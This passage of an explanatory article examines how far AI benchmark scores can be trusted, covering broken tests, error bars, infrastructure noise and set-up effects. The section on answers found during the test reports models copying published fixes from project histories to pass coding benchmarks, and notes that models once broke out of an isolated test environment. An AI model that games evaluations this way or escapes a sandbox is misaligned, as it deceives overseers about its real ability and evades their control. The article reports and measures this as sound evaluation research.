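| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests too strict | 258 (35%) |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Below its quality threshold | 270 (37%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Repaired or removed | 480 (66%) |

The count of 480 tasks is much higher than the other estimates, but for 247 of them the main problem was in the grading software or the test environment. The remaining 233 make up 32% of the benchmark, which is close to the other estimates. The audits may not have picked the same tasks.

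### What strict and weak tests do to a score

Overly strict tests lower the scores of models that solve tasks honestly. Aggarwal and Hu also checked SWE-bench Verified and flagged 117 of its 500 tasks, although human reviewers had already screened them all. Their method was fairly reliable on cases with a known answer, catching 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagging 4% of the good ones. On average, the 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

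That could just mean the flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each entry, or 6.6 to 12 points. The true correction is probably smaller, because when they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes also passed, and many of those were presumably wrong.

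Weak tests raise scores by letting wrong fixes pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes strengthening them by writing tests for code that the old ones never reached, then creating plausible but wrong fixes and adding tests that catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). This would lower the average score of the 30 leading entries from about 74% to 59%. But it is hard to make a test stricter without making it unfair. At first, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to the original fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

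Scores on the same leaderboard may therefore be up to 12 points too low for one reason and about 15 points too high for another. These errors don't reliably cancel, because they affect different tasks and different models.

Broken tasks also put a rough ceiling on the score a model can reach honestly. If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, the ceiling is above 70%, because some of the broken tasks only have weak tests, which a correct fix still passes. OpenAI's agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and its engineers put 9.4% there. A correct solution should fail on the other broken tasks, which make up 23.3% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 24.7% by the engineers'. That puts the ceiling at 75% to 77%, below the best model's score of 80.3%.

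A score above the ceiling is a warning, because the model must have passed tests that its instructions gave it no way to satisfy. It isn't proof of a leak, since models sometimes choose the same names or error messages as the original programmers. If models passed 31% of the tasks with such tests, as the leading entries did on Verified, the ceiling would rise to about 83% or 84%. Cursor measured 87.1% for Opus 4.8, which is above even that higher ceiling.

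### Answers found during the test

Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). When Cursor removed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, just below the ceiling. Opus 4.6, from two versions earlier, lost less than a point.

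On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Cursor published figures for all three versions at max effort:

| Model version | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

Opus 4.8 seems to be 14.8 points better than Opus 4.6 with open access, but it is only 6.0 points better with restricted access. Restricting access therefore removes about 60% of the apparent improvement.

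Restricting access may also have blocked legitimate research, such as reading documentation, so the drop could overstate the problem. Cursor also sells a competing model, but it reported that its own Composer 2.5 lost even more on SWE-Bench Pro, 20.7 points. Dan and colleagues found an effect of similar size. One leading model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of these once the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. The 114 lost tasks amount to 15.6 points.

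A jump on a single benchmark can reveal such cases. One weekend, a model that the developer Poolside was training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, with no similar gain elsewhere. According to Adams, Patankar and Martin in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the team was immediately suspicious and found that the model had been getting solutions from the projects' histories. Outsiders can do a similar check by comparing a new version's gain on a public benchmark with its gains on other tests of the same skill.

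### What private, fresh and expert-written tests cost

The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret, which keeps them out of the training data. But *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that answers can arrive in other ways. A private medical test may draw on published case reports that are in the model's training data. A new maths problem may follow such a familiar pattern that the model can solve it without the intended reasoning. A model with internet access may find the answer during the test. Blocking access usually prevents that, but in July 2026 models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment. Testing a closed model also means sending the private questions to its developer's servers, so the tester has to trust the developer not to keep them.

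Fresh tasks rely less on secrecy, but someone has to keep producing them and rerun the older models on each new set. When releases are weeks apart, very few tasks may be newer than both versions.

OpenAI now wants experienced software developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. Good quality seems achievable. *SWEPatchTest* audited DeepSWE, the benchmark that replaced SWE-Bench Pro at Artificial Analysis, and kept 110 of its 113 tasks, compared with 461 of 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. But expert work is expensive, and Verified still had many faults after a large review by OpenAI.

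Scale AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, version 2, in October 2026. For this version, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking 200 flagged tasks, about two hours on each. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, another engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. Version 2 has 642 tasks, and Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them, so many of the remaining failures on the old version were probably caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the code fixes that solve the tasks are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their controls stop models from looking up answers but not from remembering them.

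Some of the tests also remain too weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks from version 2. That is a much higher rate than on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (2 of 62 tasks) or Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (1 of 67), though it doesn't mean any model submitted such a fix.

Outsiders found these faults because they could read the tasks, and it took the blogger a day. If a private benchmark had the same faults, every model that solved the tasks legitimately would level off at around 75%, and outsiders would see what looked like a hard test that models hadn't yet mastered. Private tests already account for most of the weight in the Intelligence Index, so this risk is not small.

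A benchmark's owner could reduce the risk of broken tasks going unnoticed by letting outside engineers inspect a random sample in confidence. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a sample of 50 would contain about 15 bad ones, more than enough to reveal the problem. The owner could also publish all the tasks when it retires the test. Anyone could then check the old scores, but by then the developers would probably have replaced the models that earned them.

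## Whether a small difference in scores is real

Even on a benchmark with no leaks or broken tasks, a model would get a slightly different score if it were tested again. The designers could also have picked other tasks, some of which would have suited the model better. A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A grader that is itself a model can give different verdicts on the same answer. In agent tests, a model can also fail a task because the computer runs out of memory or time.

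Together these effects can easily be larger than the gap between two releases. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified in twelve set-ups, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. They changed nothing between runs of the same set-up, yet the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. They warn that a gain of 2 or 3 points measured with single runs may be noise.

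### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, borrows the remedy from other experimental sciences. It treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks and asks how far the score would move with another sample. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. When each task gets one attempt, the formula accounts for chance variation in both the answers and the choice of tasks.

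When two scores come from separate samples of tasks, the difference between them is noisier than either score. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. The scores must then differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

### Comparing two versions task by task

Two versions of a model are usually given the same test, which allows a much better comparison, task by task. Only tasks that exactly one version solves help show which is better.

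Suppose the new version solves 400 of 500 tasks and the old one 385, a gain of 3 points. The standard error of that gain depends on how many tasks each version solved alone:

| New version alone | Old version alone | Gain | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points | 3.9 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points | 1.9 |
| 115 | 100 | 3.0 points | 2.9 points | 1.0 |

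A launch table would show 80% and 77% in all three cases. The gain is almost certainly real in the top row, but it could easily be luck in the bottom row. The middle row falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, with an interval from −0.1 to 6.1 points. It would have passed that threshold if there had been 24 tasks that only the old version solved, instead of 25.

The threshold therefore means little in a close case. Missing it doesn't show that the versions are equally good, and 3 points is still the best estimate of the gain. If the prices are the same, a buyer who has to choose should pick the new version.

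The figure in the middle row is √(65 − 15²/500) / 500, where 65 is the number of tasks on which the versions disagreed. For tests that give partial credit, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, describes a method that needs no formula. It randomly swaps or keeps the two models' scores on each task, and repeats this 20,000 times. If the swapped data rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

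Readers of a launch table can't do any of this because they see only the totals. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. Developers can do this easily for their own versions but often not for a rival's, because totals copied from a rival can't be paired. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, for example, took competitors' figures from the competitors' cards, according to Digital Applied (2026).

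### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

Running each task several times averages out the luck in the model's answers. It does nothing about the luck in which tasks the test contains. With K runs per task, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

(variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

Miller calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance of the average score on a test where the chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running the test twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

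Data from Bjarnason and colleagues can be used to check this on real agents. One of their models averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, so random variation between runs accounted for about half of the variance. For a stronger model that averaged 63.5%, the share was only about a quarter. Repeating runs would therefore make comparisons involving the first model quite a lot more precise, but would help much less with the stronger one.

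Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each. For a model that scores around 50%, counting these as 198 separate tasks would give a standard error of 3.6 points. On Miller's assumptions the correct figure is 4.6, and no number of repeats would bring it below 3.6. If the model always solved the same 33 tasks and always failed the others, the standard error would be 6.2 however many times it ran them.

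Counting repeated runs of the same task as independent results can change whether a difference is significant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares two configurations on five tasks, running each configuration three times per task. Averaging the three runs leaves five paired results and a test statistic of 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance. With 15 independent pairs, the threshold would have been about 2.14, and a statistic of 2.41 would have exceeded it.

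Adding judges doesn't increase the number of tasks either. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built on real scientific requests, had three judges score every run, giving 4,806 assessments, but it still bases its confidence intervals on a sample of 178 tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, so the design can't separate ability from random variation between runs.

Some published intervals cover only the variation between runs, which is how much the score would move if someone repeated the same test. A buyer with other tasks needs the wider interval, which is based on tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports an interval between runs to match the practice of DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, but uses the one based on tasks for its headline. *SimuVerity* (2026), which follows Miller, also distinguishes the two.

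Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, doesn't remove the randomness very well. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. The setting can also change what the test measures. One model in their study scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

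### How large a gap the current tests can detect

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test would detect four times out of five. Applied to eight of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, with Miller's evenly spread difficulties and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, it gives these figures:

| Test | Tasks × runs | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
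| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 × 1 | 3.4 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 × 1 | 5.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 × 1 | 7.3 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 × 3 | 11.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 × 5 | 11.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 × 3 | 15.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 × 3 | 16.3 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 × 5 | 18.7 |

These figures are rough and probably too pessimistic for two neighbouring versions, which tend to fail the same tasks. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.9, the figure for Terminal-Bench 4.0 falls to about 12 points, which is still far more than most releases gain. Buyers care most about the tests of long, realistic work, which have few tasks because each is expensive to write and run.

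Averaging across the whole index reduces the error. On the same assumptions, the difference between two models' index scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, leaving out AA-Briefcase, which uses an Elo rating. A gap below 3 points could therefore be chance, so Gemini 4 Neon's one-point lead over Carbon may not reflect a real difference. Fable 5.2's 16-point gain over Fable 5.1 is far too large to explain that way.

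### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, which often isn't true. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Using Anthropic models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 without it. The 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths problems in several languages, accounting for the grouping nearly doubled the standard error.

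AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, but they belong to just four simulated projects. According to Artificial Analysis, each task is a separate run, and later tasks can start from the same reference files for every model, so one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the project. The tasks in a project still share a subject and source documents. If results within a project had a correlation of only 0.1, the 91 tasks would give about as much information as 29 independent ones. With just four projects, even a standard error corrected for this correlation would be unreliable.

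The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from at most 12 software projects, so the figure of 1.8 points in the first example is probably too low for that benchmark.

### Reading fifteen benchmarks at once

A 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable for one comparison, but the risk adds up quickly across the many comparisons in a launch table. If two versions were equally good and took 15 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The chance of at least one significant gain for the new version would be 32%.

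The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of benchmarks. With 15 benchmarks, a gain then needs to be 2.94 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the 500-task example, where the standard error was 1.6 points, the required gain would rise from 3.1 to 4.7 points.

Holm's method is a little less strict. It tests the most convincing result against 5%/15, the next against 5%/14 and so on, and stops at the first result that fails. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses it when comparing models with the leader, and *SciLENS* (2026), a paper on research agents, uses it across six benchmarks. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 138 comparisons without any correction, so about seven would look significant even if nothing differed, but it draws no rankings from them.

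Some gains remain significant after any of these corrections, such as the rise from 32.4% to 49.1% between the two Fables on FrontierCode 2.0. If Anthropic used the same 132 tasks as Artificial Analysis, a rough calculation with one attempt per task and no pairing puts the gain at 2.8 standard errors. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results raises it to 4.0, well above the threshold for 15 benchmarks.

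Corrections like these are appropriate for identifying which benchmarks improved, but too strict for a reader who only wants to know whether the new version is better overall. If it gained on 13 of 15 benchmarks, that would be good evidence even if no single gain was significant, because two equally good versions would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the benchmarks are independent and that the developer didn't pick them after seeing the results.

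### Noise from the machines

A standard error also assumes that both models took the same test, and on agent benchmarks the test includes the computers it runs on. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to memory and processor limits. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends for it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

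Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource limits:

- From the strict limit to three times that limit, the share of tasks that crashed fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score hardly changed (p = 0.40), because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway.
- From three times the limit to no limit, crashes fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible before.

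The total difference was 6 points (p < 0.01). On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python tools, which exceeds a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and complete the task. Changing the memory limit can therefore favour one version over another, so running both on the same machines doesn't completely remove the problem.

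The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also saw pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but did not measure this. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

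More tasks or more runs on the same machines won't average out error caused by differences in set-up. The risk is greatest when a developer tests the new version but reuses the old version's score from an earlier launch. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. That threshold is rather generous, because it rests partly on ordinary confidence intervals of 1 to 2 points, whereas the interval for a score of 80% on 500 tasks is 3.5 points either way.

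### A 29-point lead, with and without its interval

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* listed Fable 5.1 at 1853 and Opus 5 at 1824 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work. The scores are Elo ratings, so a 29-point lead means that graders should prefer Fable 5.1's work in about 54% of comparisons. Its table gives no confidence interval for either rating. The same day, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reported that the intervals overlap and that the lead is "within the confidence interval". Fable 5.1's 130-point lead over Fable 5 corresponds to about 68% of comparisons and is much harder to attribute to chance.

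Two ratings can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If their standard errors are equal, the difference is significant once it reaches 2.8 standard errors, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9. Readers who treat every overlap as a tie will therefore miss some real gains.

Intervals that don't overlap are strong evidence of a real difference if they are calculated properly. On AA-3D, a test in which models build interactive 3D scenes, the interval is 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). But reviewers cast all their votes on the same 55 tasks, so these intervals are too narrow if they were calculated as though each vote were independent.

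### Who publishes error bars

Miller works at Anthropic, but the company only partly follows the advice. Its announcement of Fable 5.1 covers seven benchmarks and gives a standard error for only one, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, where it ranges from 3.5 to 4.5 points depending on the model. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated these figures, but their size is plausible, because 70 tasks with five runs each would give about 4.1 points on Miller's assumptions. By this measure, Fable 5.1's lead of 27.9 points over Fable 5 is clearly real, but it is not at all clear whether Opus 5's lead of 4.3 points over Fable 5 is real.

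Outside evaluators also report uncertainty inconsistently. Artificial Analysis gives intervals for its Elo ratings, but the summary on its page for Fable 5.2 shows an index score of 65 with no interval. Epoch AI includes intervals on its index.

*Claude Fable 5.1*, from Vals AI, another company that tests models, gives a margin for 29 of its 32 scores. On SRE Bench the model scored 22.90% ± 2.60 on 262 tasks, and 2.60 is what the formula gives for one standard error. Readers who take it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is. Two of the margins are ±0.00. One is for a score of 100%, where the formula always gives zero, although a model that solved 100 tasks out of 100 could still fail up to 3% of similar ones. The other is for a score of 63.33%, which can't have a standard error of zero however many tasks were tested.

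At a minimum, Miller asks developers to print the number of questions next to each score, with the standard error in brackets. Developers already know the number of questions, and readers could work out a rough standard error from that alone.

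## Whether the gain comes from the model or from how it was run

A gain can be far too large for chance and still owe much of its size to the way the developer ran the test. The weights are only one of the things that can differ between two published scores. The others are:

- The prompt. Anthropic warns that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, as thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes.
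- The harness. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7% of a set of freelance projects in a command-line harness and 0.8% in one that let it operate a screen, according to Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*.
- The tools. Fable 5 scored 72.7% on GDP.pdf in an internal harness and 87.6% when it also had Python, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*.
- The effort setting. On GDPval-AA v2, the test of office work, Claude Opus 5's settings span 407 Elo points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With a gap that size, graders should prefer the better version's work in about 91% of comparisons.
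- The number of attempts at each task, as with GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench.
- Limits on time and money. A model that needs an hour for a task will fail it under a 30-minute limit, however able it is.

### Four scores instead of two

To separate the model from the set-up, a tester has to run each version under each set-up. In this invented example, a developer has changed both:

| | Old set-up | New set-up |
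|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 46% |
| New model | 48% | 64% |

The launch table would compare 40% with 64%, a gain of 24 points. But in the old set-up, the new model scores only 8 points higher than the old one, and switching to the new set-up raises the old model's score by only 6. The other 10 points appear only when the new model runs in the new set-up, which statisticians call an interaction. This could happen if the new set-up lets a model work for hours and the old model loses track of the task long before then.

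The model's share of the 24-point gain depends on the harness, because the two interact. Switching models adds 8 points (33% of the gain) with the old harness and 18 points (75%) with the new one. The average is 13 points (54%), but it simply assigns half of the interaction to the model and half to the harness. A buyer doesn't need the average, only the figure for the harness it uses.

The new model may also do worse with a prompt than without it if the prompt contains many detailed instructions to prevent the old model's mistakes. A tester who kept that prompt for fairness would then understate the improvement.

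Measuring an interaction takes many tasks because the estimate combines the noise of four scores. If each score in the example came from a separate sample of 500 tasks, the interaction would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, so even a 10-point interaction would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero. Using the same tasks for all four runs would usually reduce this error.

Cursor used this design to test Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, running both with open and with restricted access. Opus 4.8's lead was more than twice as large with open access.

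Most launches don't report how either model scores in the other's set-up. The old model's score in the new set-up, 46% in the example, is the more useful of the two because comparing it with the new model's score shows what the new model adds for customers who use the current tools. The developer still has the old model, so it can usually get this score with one extra run.

### o3 on FrontierMath

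Several things changed between the two o3 scores on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could score over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing power used for each answer. Other models scored about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI had released and got about 10%.

BusinessGhana quotes explanations from three organisations. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. Epoch used 290 problems from February 2025, while OpenAI may have used 180 from November 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that it used less computing power at every setting than the version the foundation had tested. Wenda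 Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the newer set contained all 180 and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored about 16%.

Computing power probably explains more of the difference in scores. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which matched what Epoch later found. So the December model may have scored about 10% with ordinary settings too, and the released model may have been no worse at maths. Testing the released model with OpenAI's December settings would settle this, but nobody has published that result.

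OpenAI's 25% score was real, but customers couldn't get that performance from the model it released. As a measure of ability, the score is now only of historical interest, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

### Effort as a variable

Developers now let customers set how much computing power a model uses. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels on the same version of the Intelligence Index. The model scored 58 at low effort, using 13.1 million output tokens, and 66 at max effort, using 143.7 million, or 11 times as many.

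Fable 5.1's 8-point range between low and max effort is twice its 4-point lead over Fable 5, which scored 62 at max effort. Comparing Fable 5.1 at low effort with Fable 5 at max would therefore make the new version look 4 points worse.

Matching the names of the settings doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the developer decides what "max" effort allows in each version. At max effort, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, so part of the 4-point gain may come from longer reasoning.

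One remedy is to run each version at several effort levels, plot the score against the tokens used, and compare the scores at the same number of tokens. The published figures allow a rough comparison of the two Fables. Fable 5 at max must have used about 85 million tokens. Artificial Analysis found that some setting of Fable 5.1 matched or beat every higher-scoring model, including Fable 5 at max, on both score and tokens. With 85 million tokens, Fable 5.1 would therefore score at least 62, and presumably less than the 66 it reached with 143.7 million. The gain at equal tokens is therefore between zero and 4 points.

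Evaluators can also compare how many tokens each version needs to reach the same score. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. At high effort, Opus 4.5 scored 4.3 points higher with 48% fewer tokens. Longer reasoning can't explain either result, so they are much stronger evidence of a better model than a higher score alone.

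Token counts are an imperfect measure of effort because developers divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. They work best for comparing versions from one developer, if it hasn't changed how it splits text.

Comparing two versions at only one effort setting can also mislead, because which version is better may depend on how long both reason. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as strong at full effort but less efficient at medium and low effort. If that is right, its lead over Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis ran both at max effort, may be smaller for customers who choose a cheaper, lower-effort setting.

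Fable 5.2 reasons for a long time at max. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it wrote 275 million tokens on the index's nine tests, almost four times the median for other models, and took about 45 minutes per task. Fable 5.1's 143.7 million tokens come from an older version of the index, so the two totals aren't comparable.

Many customers never change the effort setting. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the same harness at default effort on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. They ran each task three times with each model. Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs and Fable 5.1 in 58, but the median run took 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1, compared with 6.8 with Fable 5. Because Fable 5 already succeeded in 90% of its runs, the tasks were too easy to show a large gain in ability. Someone who does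 similar work would notice the difference in speed more than the difference in accuracy.

Readers can judge such comparisons only if the tester publishes the settings. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, puts them beside each score:

| Model | Effort | Harness | Pass rate | Total runtime | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | ALE-Claw | 45.9% | 157 hours | 10.2 million |
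| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Max | Kimi Code | 43.4% | 61 hours | 8.5 million |
| Opus 5.5 | Max | Claude Code | 43.4% | 177 hours | 21.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Codex | 42.6% | 80 hours | 5.1 million |

The highest and lowest pass rates in the table differ by only four tasks, which could easily be chance. The differences in tokens and time are much larger. Opus 5.5 used two and a half times as many tokens as Kimi K3.1 Pro to solve the same number of tasks. The harnesses differ too, so the extra tokens may come partly from Claude Code.

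### From 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index

The operators of the Remote Labor Index (RLI) have improved the benchmark's set-up while developers have improved the models. Mazeika and colleagues built it from 240 finished freelance projects in fields including architecture, video and data analysis, which had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. Three people compare the model's work on each project with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority thinks a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equally good.

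In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5's first published figure, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before testing finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 at 41.3%.

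By July, the Center for AI Safety, which created the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, had substantially changed how it ran the models. At launch, most models ran in one of two general harnesses. In July, each ran in its maker's own coding harness, with more than 30 professional applications and a tool for operating graphical programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was originally $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

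To divide the rise between model and set-up, one would need at least one model's score under both. Scale Labs lists no such model. The next best thing is to split the rise into steps and look at what changed in each:

| Step | Rise in points | Changes besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (2.5%) to Opus 4.6 (4.2%) | 1.7 | Harness |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 (8.3%) | 4.2 | Harness, critic, budget |
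| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 (15.8%) | 7.5 | Budget |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (17.9%) | 2.1 | Not stated |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (41.3%) | 23.4 | Effort from highest to high; others not stated |

Of the 13.3 points gained by July, only the 7.5 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (56% of the rise) come from a comparison within nearly the same set-up. Even those 7.5 points may not all come from the model, since Fable 5's larger budget may have paid for more tokens as well as more expensive ones, and the new set-up may have helped Fable 5 more than it helped Opus 4.8. The other 5.8 points can't be divided between the models and the set-up.

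How much of the 38.8-point rise came from the models depends mostly on the last step. If both Fables ran in the same set-up and the same kind of judge graded them, the models account for at least 30.9 points, or about 80%. If not, only the 7.5 points from July, or 19%, have reasonably good support as gains from the models.

RLI scores depend heavily on the judge. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave 6.3%. Anthropic doesn't say in its table who ran or graded the projects, but all four of its RLI scores correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 43, 51 and 50), which would be an unlikely coincidence if it had used a smaller set. The index's operators keep 230 of the projects private, so they must have either run these tests or given Anthropic the projects. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that the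 scores came from the same set-up with human judges.

Other evidence points to the model. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort and Fable 5.1 at its highest, so a higher setting can't explain the gain. Fable 5.2 scored well above Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, which applies the same rules to every model. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights as Fable 5.2, and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, and freelance design work is hard to verify automatically, so METR's judgment supports the RLI result only indirectly. Still, 80% seems much closer to the truth than 19%.

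The set-up may have mattered little until the models were nearly good enough to use it. Near the bottom of the scale, GPT-5's results in two harnesses differed by only two projects, and GPT-5.2's results at two effort settings differed by only one. A critic can't help much if the model delivers a corrupted file and doesn't know how to repair it. A more capable model can act on the criticism, which would produce an interaction like the one in the invented example.

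Running Opus 4.6 on all 240 projects in the July set-up would provide the missing score and show how much of the 4.2-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 came from the set-up. The run would cost at most $12,000, at $50 per project. Judges took 11.4 minutes per project on average in the original study, so three judges would need about 137 hours in total, or somewhat more if better work takes longer to judge.

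### What GPT-4 could do and what it tended to do

Even with identical settings, a change in score can reflect a change in how the model tends to answer rather than in its ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

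But all 500 numbers were primes, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would have scored 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed this out and tested the models on non-prime numbers. They concluded that the versions mostly differed in which answer they gave by default.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers and revised their paper. If the scores on the primes stayed as they were, the new averages also imply a score on the composites:

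| Version | Primes only | Primes and composites | Implied score on composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% | About 70% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% | Almost 100% |

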